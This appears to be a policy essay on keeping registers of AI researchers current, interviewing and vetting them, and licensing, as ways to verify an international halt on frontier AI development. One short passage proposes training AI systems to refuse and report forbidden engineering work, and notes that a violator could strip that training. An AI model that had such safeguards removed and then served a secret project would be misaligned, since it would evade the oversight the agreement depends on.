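Policy can also change the lag without changing what anyone knows. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and companies restrict distillation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Engineers at Moonshot, a Chinese lab, would still be as skilled as before, so if the company later obtained more chips through smuggling, cloud rental or better Chinese manufacturing, it could catch up faster than its lag suggested.

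Lag also measures the progress of whole companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro depended on Moonshot's chips, code and records as well as its staff, so a lag of 93 days can't show how many of those staff could repeat the work for another employer.

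## Keeping a register current

A register of people with training know-how would start going out of date as soon as officials finished it. Labs hire, listed researchers change jobs, and companies a few months behind the frontier learn to do what only the leaders could do before. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers' employment but don't describe how anyone would keep the records up to date. Governments and analysts already run systems for other purposes that could handle most of the steps in updating a register.

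### From hiring to removal

People would usually enter the register when a company assigned them to a training run large enough to qualify. The table shows one way to handle this and later changes, in which each lab keeps the records of its own staff until they leave.

| Event | Who reports it | How the agency checks it | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts work on a qualifying run | Employer | Training and access logs | Company opens a record |
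| Moves to another covered lab | Both employers | Compares the two reports | Record moves to the new lab |
| Leaves for an outside employer | Old employer | Wage records, a call to the person | Government opens a file |
| Changes role | Employer | Access logs | Expiry period starts or stops |
| Moves abroad | The person | Visa and border records | File stays open, with a new address |
| Officials redefine restricted research | The agency | Staff records at each lab | Many names enter or leave at once |
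| Goes several years without qualifying work | The agency | Last known employer | Name comes off |

A name should also come off when the person dies or wins an appeal.

Much of the work would be recording job changes. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how top researchers keep moving between leading labs despite offers of enormous pay. In June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) listed two researchers who had gone straight to rival labs, a start-up team that Nvidia had hired together, and one unexplained departure. Employers' reports would cover the direct moves and the team, but an unexplained departure is harder to track because there may be no new employer to file a report. Axios adds that one major departure can set off others, so the agency should probably check on a leaver's closest colleagues too.

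### Who reports a change

American employers already report every new hire under a law that helps states collect child support. Within 20 days, they must send a state agency the employee's name, address and Social Security number, the date of hire, and the employer's name, address and tax number, according to the federal Office of Child Support Enforcement. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 653a*, requires the state to pass the data to a national directory within three business days of entering it.

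A government can therefore learn of most job changes across a whole workforce within about a month. But the form has no field for job title or duties, so a register would need an extra report from the labs.

The form also records hires but not departures. According to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *New Hires FAQs*, the national directory also holds quarterly wage records and unemployment claims. Officials could use these to notice that someone's pay had stopped, though perhaps not for three months or more. Visa records can show job changes sooner for foreign staff, because a new employer normally has to file a petition before taking over an H-1B work visa. They don't cover citizens who change jobs within the country.

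Self-reporting is cheap to run, and it is sometimes the only way to learn about unpaid work or a move abroad. It has worked badly for the American draft register, which requires young men to sign up at 18 and report changes of address. Millions have not done so, according to COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), a flyer from an anti-draft group. Congress has ordered the agency that runs the register to add men automatically. Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026) reported that the agency had submitted a proposed rule in March.

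The Selective Service withdrew its proposed rule for automatic draft registration on 23 July (Hasbrouck, 2026, *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration*), and as of 27 November COMD had found no published details of the programme. A draft register needs only sex, age, immigration status and address, all of which governments already record. No government database records who knows how to train AI models, so replacing self-reports with official records would be even harder for a register of AI researchers.

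### Tracking people through publications

A government that distrusts another country's reports can look for names in published work. Hannas, Chang and colleagues tried this at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) describes their pilot database of Chinese people and institutions working towards general AI.

They began with about 30 organisations. They added Chinese presenters at conferences on artificial general intelligence since 2009, authors whose journal papers matched certain keywords, and scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, whose affiliations they confirmed from email domains. Then they merged different spellings of the same name and deleted irrelevant entries. For updates, they planned to have software search papers, news and websites for 100 to 200 terms, including some scientists' names, and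 alert an analyst to anything new.

The pilot had one clear success. An outside survey had dropped Xiamen University from its list of general AI programmes, but searches in 2021 found a revived AI institute there and 93 papers co-written with the technology company Tencent.

It also missed a large research centre in Wuhan. In the journals the team searched, one school at Wuhan University ranked first in China for AI papers in 2015 and second in 2020. The team noticed only when it compiled a ranking in mid-2021, and it had earlier set aside a $10.2 million grant to a Wuhan professor as an outlier. All of this was in public sources. A register that depends on keyword alerts could likewise miss a whole institution and everyone who works there.

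The country being observed can also cut off access to the source. In April 2023 China restricted foreign access to CNKI, the journal database that supplied many of the CSET team's papers, according to Newsweek.

China runs a much larger system. Newsweek reported that Supermind, a platform in Shenzhen, would be constantly updated and would use 300 million papers and 120 million patents to locate 130 million scholars worldwide. It had cost $280 million, mostly from the city government. In a description translated in CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024), the operator offers to help employers and government bodies find, evaluate, recruit and hire talent.

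These claims come from the operator and an anonymous source, and no outsider has shown how accurate the profiles are. Recruiters can use an incomplete list. The anonymous source described a user asking for five top experts in a field and then approaching them all. Inspectors enforcing a halt would need a more complete list, because anyone they missed might be running a secret project.

CSET's and Shenzhen's methods work best on people who publish. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature for its nuclear inspections, and thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. He expects it to help against researchers who break a ban openly, for example because they object to it on principle.

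### When labs stop naming authors

LLMpeople, a public website, builds profiles of AI researchers from the reports they have signed, so it misses people whose names are withheld. It lists 754 people for Google's Gemini, 271 for Moonshot and only 134 for Anthropic, a far larger company than Moonshot. Some entries are also out of date, with several people listed under OpenAI or Google although their own profiles place them at Anthropic.

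The names a lab still publishes may not be the ones an analyst needs. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that Anthropic published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities. A foreign analyst relying on its papers would learn the names of many safety researchers but few of the people who train the models. If a lab stopped naming authors altogether, the analyst's list would still include everyone named in the lab's last report, but nobody hired since.

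Commercial data could fill part of the gap. The sales page *Former Frontier AI Lab Employees* offers more than 2,600 records of people who have left OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Mistral or Cohere, with their current employers and contact details. The records include sales and product staff and depend on career histories that someone joining a secret project could stop updating. A lab's own government could demand its payroll, so anonymous authorship mostly hinders foreign governments trying to check that payroll.

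### What a delay costs

Simple arithmetic shows how many people a slow register would miss. Suppose the number of qualified people grows at a steady rate g, and each one reaches the register d years after qualifying. Today's register then contains everyone who had qualified d years ago, so:

Share listed = e^(−gd)

If the population doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and a register with a six-month delay misses 29% of the qualified people. If officials stop adding names, it misses half after one year and three-quarters after two.

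| Yearly growth in qualified people | Missing with a one-month delay | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 60% | 4% | 21% | 38% |
| 100% (doubling) | 6% | 29% | 50% |
| 200% (tripling) | 9% | 42% | 67% |

Nobody has measured the real growth rate. The number of people credited on DeepSeek's main papers rose by 60% in a year, but that is one company. The formula also assumes that growth is steady, that the delay is the same for everyone, that officials eventually find every qualified person, and that nobody stops qualifying. If officials never found 10% of qualified people, a register with a six-month delay would be missing 36% of a population that doubled yearly. The missing would include all the newest people, who have less experience but may know the latest methods.

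Skills also age. Let s be the yearly rate at which people stop qualifying because their knowledge is out of date, and let g now be the growth that remains after these losses. More newcomers are then waiting for an entry at any time, and the share listed falls to e^(−(g+s)d). If officials never remove anyone, the share of entries that are still current eventually settles at:

Share current = g × e^(−sd) / (g + s)

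Suppose know-how lasts five years on average (s = 0.2) and 10,000 people now qualify. If the number of qualified people doubles every year and the register has a six-month delay, it would hold about 9,110 names. Of those, 2,710 would be out of date, and 3,600 qualified people would be missing, although the total would make the register look nearly complete. With 20% yearly growth instead, only 1,740 would be missing, but the register would eventually grow to 19,140 names, more than half of them out of date.

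Under a halt, few new people would qualify and published methods would change slowly, so delays in updating the register would matter less. Old know-how would probably stay useful for longer.

### How a fixed definition swells

The population a register must cover grows partly because more people meet a fixed definition each year. If the register covers everyone who has worked on a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, it will include people on ordinary projects as computing gets cheaper.

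In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross such thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30–40% of it to training, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts for the running total, with 90% intervals in brackets.

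| Training compute | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The European Union's AI Act uses the lower threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts faster growth in the number of models above the higher threshold. It projects about 10 by 2026, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from about 60 to 500. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. The database leaves out many smaller models, so the totals are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier.

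If the number of models rose sevenfold, the number of people would rise by less, because companies use many of the same staff again. At South Korea's A.X project, only eight of the 43 people named in the second report were new. New companies, though, would bring new teams. If each of the 142 models that Kumar and Manning expect to pass 10^25 between 2024 and 2028 added 100 people, the register would gain 14,200 names, more than doubling a list of 10,000. A growing share of those listed would be people whose work was far behind the frontier.

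### Moving thresholds and expiry dates

One remedy is to raise the threshold as the largest training run grows. Kumar and Manning tested a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that the rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Epoch AI is less certain, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models near the frontier.

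A steady number would help an agency plan its staffing. The agency would also need to know the size of the largest training run, but Epoch AI notes that frontier developers have been publishing fewer training details.

The more serious objection concerns older models. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a record-setting model falls below a tenth of the frontier after about 17 months. Its makers still know how to build it, and better algorithms have made that cheaper. A government protecting a national lead could accept a rising threshold, since it cares most about what its rivals don't yet have. Under a halt, raising the threshold would be a mistake, because the older model would be as dangerous as before.

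Expiry dates remove old entries whatever the threshold. An entry could lapse three years after the person's last qualifying work unless the agency gave a reason to renew it. Any choice of period is a guess. If people keep their know-how for five years on average and lose it at a constant rate, 55% would still have it after three years and 37% after five. A short check of recent work before each expiry would identify some of these people. Restrictions could also end before the entry does. For example, a travel limit could lapse after one year and the listing after five.

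A register of only the people who work at the frontier now would be the shortest, and might suit a government that wants to know whom its rivals are likely to recruit this year. It would be a poor basis for a halt, because it would leave out staff at a lab four months behind and, like any test based on current access, would drop people who resigned.

### The register as a target

An accurate register would be very useful to foreign spies and recruiters. Intruders stole comparable records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, in two thefts disclosed in 2015. *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015), from Rep. Wittman's office, lists 4.2 million people affected by the theft of personnel records and 21.5 million by the theft of background investigation records. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million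 people impacted by breach of OPM's background investigation databases*, so the thefts affected some 22.1 million in all. The intruders had access to the investigation records from May 2014 to April 2015.

The files included financial histories and, in some cases, notes from investigators' interviews. The Press Herald reported that they also named relatives and friends, and that a foreign intelligence service could have used the files to recruit spies. The thieves probably got records of most checks carried out since 2000. Months after the disclosure, OPM's *Cyber Statement 9.23* (2015) raised the number of people whose fingerprints had been stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million, because officials had found archived records not previously analysed.

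A register of AI researchers would contain thousands of times fewer names than the OPM files, but each name would be more useful to a spy. A spy with the OPM files still had to work out which of 21.5 million people were worth approaching. The register would already be limited to such people, and might show who had led which training run and who had just lost a job.

Keeping the names secret would achieve little, since companies already sell lists of former lab employees. The agency should focus mainly on protecting information that isn't for sale, such as interview notes, details of foreign contacts and officials' judgements of each person's skill. It could store these separately from the names, or avoid collecting some of them. Border officers could submit a name and get a yes or no, without holding a copy of the list. Deleting expired entries would also limit the damage if the register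 were stolen.

An international agreement makes registers harder to protect from theft. Scher and colleagues would give both the United States and China full access to any registers, so a thief would only have to break into the less secure of the two governments' systems.

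## What inspectors can learn from listed researchers

A register lets inspectors interview listed researchers, check where they work and make sure they know how to report a violation. This relies on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips. It treats interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence gathering as three separate safeguards. All three are fairly cheap, but their reliability is unclear because a government might pick a small, loyal group and watch it closely.

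The size of the group matters a great deal. If each of n people has an independent chance p of exposing a secret project in a given year, then:

Chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person on a project has a 1% chance of exposing it within a year, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure in that time, and a project of 25 people has a 22% chance. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the figures fall to 18% and 2.5%. Nobody knows the real chance per person. These figures also assume that members act independently, but a government that frightens one member probably frightens them all.

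When AI systems do engineering work, fewer people need to know about a forbidden project. Baker and colleagues suggest training these systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could have that training removed, but whoever removed it would be another person who knew about the project.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident and call interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective. Both papers rely on earlier literature and conversations with experts, and neither tests the methods at an AI company.

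### What an interviewer would ask

An inspector would usually learn more by asking an engineer to check what her employer has declared about her work than by asking whether she has broken the rules. Suppose a lab declares that it used one of its clusters throughout March to train a model to read medical scans. An engineer who ran the cluster would know if this was false. Inspectors could follow up any differences between her account of that month and a colleague's, but matching accounts could be either truthful or rehearsed.

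The declaration could contain trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to protect them. The company loads the relevant files, such as training code and a breakdown of chip use, onto a single computer. The engineer reads the parts about her own work while an inspector and a company representative supervise from seats where they can't see the screen or keyboard. This keeps the code from the inspector and prevents the company from watching what the engineer does with it. The inspector may also take away a hash, a short string calculated from the files, to check that the company has made the same declaration elsewhere.

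Both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. The company could then ask its staff whether an inspector had pressed them for secrets, but that conversation would also give a manager a chance to press them about what they had told the inspector.

The meeting place also matters, because an employee's office or computer may be bugged. Baker and colleagues would hold the meetings in a building that the inspectors secure, perhaps near the company's offices. The company would have to send relevant staff there regularly, and every visit would be the same length so that a whistleblower didn't stand out. A company might send impostors, so inspectors could look up each visitor's publications and ask technical questions that someone in that job should be able to answer.

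A register of people with training know-how would leave out some of the best witnesses. Electricians, security guards, suppliers and accountants may know about a hidden data centre without knowing how to train a model. Inspectors couldn't interview everyone, since a large chip manufacturer or cloud company can have 100,000 employees, but they should be able to invite people who aren't on the register.

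### Interviews in Iraq

UN inspectors questioned weapons scientists in Iraq in the months before the 2003 invasion. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), they had the legal power to interview anyone, inside Iraq or abroad, with or without an Iraqi official present. UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, was the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

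In *An Update on Inspection* (2003), Blix put Iraq's list of weapons scientists at about 480 names after additions, far fewer than the more than 3,500 known to earlier inspectors. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (2003), he had counted 117 people in the chemical field, 120 in the biological field and 156 in missiles on the original list. He called it inadequate because it left out people whom Iraq itself had named in earlier declarations.

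Blix wanted the scientists' names partly because Iraq said it had no more documents, and witnesses could fill the gaps. He also wanted to know where the scientists now worked. A full list showing that they had moved to civilian jobs would have given some support to Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended.

The interviews went badly at first. Iraqi officials known as minders accompanied the inspectors. There were sometimes five minders to each inspector, until Iraq agreed in January to keep the ratio to about one to one. Minders had interrupted and intimidated witnesses in the 1990s, so UNMOVIC asked to see people alone. Those it invited refused to come without an official or, in some cases, a tape recorder. One man arrived at a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on keeping a witness in the room, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA. Blix suggested that these people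 might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. If so, they refused out of fear, and their refusal did not show that they knew of hidden weapons.

The table gives running totals for UNMOVIC's requests. The last two rows come from Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

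| Date in 2003 | Asked for a private interview | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

The timing suggests that the government strongly influenced who agreed. On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage people to accept. The first three to accept had all previously refused, and changed their minds just before Blix returned to Baghdad for talks in February. Seven more agreed in the week before his March report, when war was close. The private interviews were useful. Blix said in his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that the first three interviews were informative, and UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes a later interview of about four hours with a senior scientist.

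Blix still doubted that anyone could speak freely inside Iraq. On 7 March he said he would soon ask for interviews abroad, but the inspectors left eleven days later.

In February, Iraq named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. This was one of its shortest lists and may have been its most useful. Everyone on it had witnessed a particular event, so inspectors could ask each person what they had destroyed, where and how much. Blix also reasoned that a government able to name the participants must still have records of the quantities. Iraq later provided similar lists for biological weapons and missiles, but the inspectors had to leave before they could interview the people who had destroyed anthrax. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a list of everyone who worked on one training run.

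### What the scientists had hidden

After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and questioned the scientists again. In the most revealing case, Iraq had declared about 8,500 litres of anthrax and said it had destroyed all of it in 1991 at the Hakam weapons plant. UN inspectors found signs that Iraq had made more. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Rihab Taha, who had run Hakam, told her American interrogators that her staff had moved some of the anthrax, treated it with chemicals to make it harmless, and dumped it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces.

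The Iraqi scientists never told the UN where they had dumped their anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* gives their main reason as fear that the regime would find out. The group thought there was only a very small chance that any undeclared anthrax had survived until the war, although it could not prove this. The scientists' central claim, that they had no anthrax left, was therefore probably true, but the UN could not accept Iraq's account because the scientists had lied about how much they made and where it went.

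Even in a private room, Taha's team would have needed to trust that their answers would never reach Baghdad. AI engineers could have similar reasons to lie. An engineer might hide a failed project from her chief executive, or conceal that she had used the company's chips for a private business. An inspector who caught the lie could easily mistake it for evidence of a secret frontier project.

Interviewers can also disbelieve people who are telling the truth. *Case Study*, a chapter of an official American inquiry, says that American intelligence agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, two leading nuclear scientists, Jaffar Dhai Jaffar and a colleague named Obeidi, correctly said it had not. Dawn's *Scientists deny Iraq had WMDs* reported that CIA analysts still thought Obeidi was holding something back.

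Detaining the scientists did not solve the problem. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) reports the final findings of Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group. American forces had often detained the wrong people, and "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators had questioned them. Two years after the invasion, about 105 scientists and officials were still detained, though Duelfer no longer needed them. Anyone interviewing AI researchers would need to know a good deal about how models are trained and be willing to believe an unremarkable answer.

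### Checking where people work

An employment check can be as simple as calling the employer and then looking at wage records, but this only establishes who pays a person, not what they do. A government could put an engineer on the payroll of a medical imaging firm while she worked on a secret project. Inspectors would be more likely to notice if they visited the firm, spoke to her supposed colleagues and asked her to explain a recent piece of her work.

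Some researchers will disappear from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. He was right, but he had noticed a whole field stop publishing. When a single AI researcher stops, the reason is usually harmless. She may have retired, fallen ill, had a child, joined a start-up that has not announced itself, or stayed at a lab that no longer names its authors.

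Suppose a register lists 10,000 people and 5% of them disappear from view each year for innocent reasons. If another 25 disappear into a secret project, inspectors will see about 525 disappearances, fewer than one in twenty of them connected to the project. Even if the innocent rate were only 1%, four out of five disappearances would be innocent. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real one. A careful government would also keep its recruits visible, with a plausible job and an occasional paper, so the project's share of disappearances could be even lower.

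Several people disappearing from one team is stronger evidence than a single disappearance. At the 5% rate, the chance that five or more members of a 20-person team disappear in the same year by coincidence is about 0.26%. Among 500 such teams, inspectors would expect one or two coincidental cases a year. The real number would be higher because colleagues often leave together to start a company, but inspectors could still investigate a handful of teams thoroughly. When other researchers disappear, the sensible first step is a phone call.

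### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can tell inspectors outright what is happening and where to look, while an interviewer has to catch an inconsistency. But it is hard to persuade someone to take the risk of reporting. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. Baker and colleagues cite awards of about $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of at least $2 billion. To discourage people from inventing accusations for money, they suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the report independently.

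Money is little use to a whistleblower in prison, so Baker and colleagues list asylum among the possible incentives. Scher would extend it to the whistleblower's family, since a government could otherwise punish relatives left behind. But the family would have to get out of the country first. An engineer whose government has taken her passport would need a reporting channel that kept her identity secret permanently.

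Leaders could also make reporting a duty. Scher cites as precedent a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. A similar public order would make it harder for the government that issued it to recruit for a secret project, because every recruit would have heard its leader call such work a serious offence. It would have less effect in a country where people assume such orders are for show.

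### Signed statements

Scher models regular compliance statements, signed by several employees, on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This American law requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements.

A signed statement proves little about the research itself, because someone in the chip-buying department can honestly sign without knowing about a project elsewhere in the company. But people who do know must either lie under their own names or refuse to sign, and inspectors could start with anyone who refused. The method would work better if inspectors chose the signatories from the company's records of each training run, because the company would choose people who knew nothing. If the government had ordered the project, the signatories would have no reason to fear prosecution at home.

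### Lie detection

A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the main scientific review of its use in screening American government employees. The reviewers drew on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, and concluded that polygraphs could tell lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is almost certainly less accurate, because the examiner has no particular event to ask about and must use vague questions that honest people interpret differently.

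The review works through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a better test than the evidence supports.

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

A register of AI researchers might also contain about 10,000 people, very few of them working on a secret project, so the results would probably be similar. The National Research Council, like Scher, accepts a failed test as a reason to investigate further, but at the first setting that would mean investigating 1,606 people to find eight.

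The errors may also be distributed unfairly. Truthful people can react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. Both could be true of a Chinese-born engineer in an American lab. A trained spy may be able to control the reactions that the machine measures.

Polygraphs sometimes lead people to confess, and the prospect of a test may deter some violations. But the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when attached to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

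Better lie-detection technology would make interviews far more informative, and Scher suggests funding research into it. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because the technology could be abused. Their caution is reasonable, because a government with a reliable lie detector could use it on dissidents as easily as on engineers. The National Research Council worried more about misplaced trust in the polygraph, since officials who believe in the test may relax other checks on anyone who passes.

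## Licensing individual researchers

A researcher on a register may do any work that no other rule forbids. Where researchers need a personal licence, the work is illegal until the government gives them permission, which it can refuse, limit to certain work, let expire or revoke.

Licensing also requires people to apply before they can work, whereas officials have to find the people who belong on a register. If inspectors find an unlicensed engineer directing a large training run, that is an offence whatever the model was for. These advantages help little against a government running a secret project, which could license its own staff or ignore the rule.

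### Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls access to pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, smallpox and ricin. A laboratory must register before holding any of them. It then names each person who will need access, and that person sends their details to the government. An FBI unit searches electronic records for anything that disqualifies them under federal law, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The program then grants or refuses access.

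eCFR's *§ 73.10 Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* counts anyone who could get hold of an agent as having access, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. Officials may refuse, limit or revoke approval if a federal agency reasonably suspects someone of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts three years at most. When a laboratory ends a person's access, it must tell the government immediately and explain why.

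According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 8,902 people had approval and 230 organisations were registered with the program at the end of 2024. The number of approved people is close to the 10,000 who might belong on a first register of AI researchers, so vetting that many individuals is feasible. The program granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals. It rejected 18 people, of whom seven were in the country unlawfully and six had serious convictions. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

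A refusal rate of about 0.4% could mean that unsuitable people don't apply, or that the check catches very few of them. The check looks for a bad record, so a scientist with a clean record who meant to steal a culture would pass. In 2012 the government tightened the rules for the most dangerous agents. Laboratories that hold these agents now have to assess staff before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards (Federal Register, 2012).

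Approved scientists still need separate permission for three kinds of restricted experiment. One is making a pathogen resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. In 2024 the program received two such requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

The program has no record of any deaths among laboratory workers, or illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. Personal vetting may have contributed to this safety, but so may the inspections, which numbered 196 in 2024.

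### Examining reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who operates the controls of a commercial power reactor or a research reactor, and everyone who supervises those operators. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* reports about 3,600 active operators at power reactors and 350 at other reactors.

This licence depends on skill. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, an operator must score at least 80% on a written paper of 75 questions. A senior operator, who directs other operators, takes a paper of 100 questions and needs 80% overall and 70% on the 25 questions about the senior job. Both must also pass an operating test.

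The NRC writes at least four of the initial examinations for commercial plants each year. NRC's *Final 2025 Supporting Statement 10 CFR Part 55 Operators' Licenses* (2025) explains that the plants write the rest for their own candidates and the NRC reviews them. According to NRC figures, at least 70% of the written examinations over ten years had no failures. The examinations aren't necessarily easy, because a plant has good reason to put forward only candidates who are ready.

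The licence conditions in the eCFR require operators to keep requalifying, have a medical examination every two years and report any felony conviction within 30 days. The licence lasts six years, but under the NRC's *§ 55.55 Expiration* it ends sooner if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant or the company decides the operator no longer needs a licence.

Individual licences make most sense where one person's mistake can cause a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recently relaxed its individual licensing requirement for operators of some new reactors, through optional rules that took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Plants that can show their design prevents accidents without relying on human action can use "generally licensed" operators instead (Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed,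 Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*).

### What transfers to knowledge and code

The rules for biologists who handle anthrax and for reactor operators both control access to something people lose when they leave the job. An AI engineer who leaves keeps her know-how, so an AI licence would have to cover activities, such as directing a training run, as well as access to weights and code.

| Feature | Pathogens | Reactors | AI research |
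|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Access to a listed agent | Working or supervising the controls | Access to weights and code, or a defined activity |
| Main test | Records check | Written and practical examinations | A records check transfers easily, an examination less so |
| When permission ends | After three years, or when access ends | After six years, or on leaving the company | Any period would do, but the know-how remains |
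| How a breach shows | Missing material, inspections | Unlicensed person at the controls | Use of many chips; very little for small experiments |

Theft of a file is also harder to notice than theft of biological material. A biology laboratory can compare its inventory with what is in the freezer. In 2024 the Select Agent Program alerted the FBI to nine losses, eight of which resulted from poor record-keeping. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

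The separate permission for restricted experiments looks more promising, because it already applies to an activity. It resembles the controlled research class in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But the biological program defines only three kinds of experiment, and one definition includes a numerical limit for toxicity. Nobody has a comparable number for how dangerous a new training method is. An AI laboratory also tries many ideas in a week, and a regulator used to two requests a year could not review them all.

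The pathogen system is a precedent only for a narrow licence. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that no general federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety beyond the listed agents. In the United States, biologists need a licence for access to anthrax but not to do biology in general. A law requiring a licence for all research on training methods would go much further.

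### Proposals to license AI engineers

Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, sets out a detailed plan for licensing individual AI engineers. She argues that harmful AI products come from engineering decisions, and that companies reward engineers for building quickly. Regulators lack the expertise to supervise those decisions, and lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed. Her example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some were in use within four weeks, but later reviews found basic errors and concluded that the tools were not ready for patients.

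Under her plan, nobody could build a commercial AI product without a licence from a federal board. Applicants would need suitable training and proof of competence. The board would decide which jobs count as AI engineering, including whether assembling training data or testing a model does. Engineers who broke its technical or ethical standards could face fines, retraining, limits on their work, suspension or the loss of their licence.

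Sharma also wants one person to give final approval to each AI product and answer for all of it, from the data to the safety tests. A professional committee applied the same principle to engineers after a walkway collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people. The lead engineer argued that others had been responsible for their own parts of the work, but the committee decided that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

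A licence could also strengthen an engineer's position against her employer. A hospital can't make a doctor see so many patients that the care becomes negligent, because the doctor could refuse and point to the rules of the profession. A licensed AI engineer told to skip a safety test could do the same. This is probably the best argument for licensing individuals rather than companies, since a company's licence gives no such protection to an employee who objects.

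Other proposals are much less detailed. An article in the Law Society Gazette, which CLEAR's *Opinion article* summarises, proposes regulating anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business". That could include a programmer at a small firm who has never worked on a frontier model. A short piece in Lawfare argues for licences that AI experts would administer themselves, as in medicine and law. Sharma told an interviewer at Fordham that she wanted to provoke, and that some people loved the paper and others hated it.

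These proposals are mainly meant to make products safer, and they would need big changes to support a halt. Sharma exempts academic research and open-source work, so a doctoral student with a faster training method and eight chips would need no licence. She also wants the licence to be portable so that engineers can leave the big companies and found competitors, but governments enforcing a halt would want fewer new frontier companies.

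### Licensing the company or the training run

Proposals would more often license organisations than individual researchers. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three tiers of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit a risk management plan that included how to shut the system down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 operations a second, and have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Developers building products on a licensed model would need an application licence.

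In a version for other countries, ControlAI adds that the regulator could take away a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. Some prohibitions, such as a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, would apply even below the computing thresholds.

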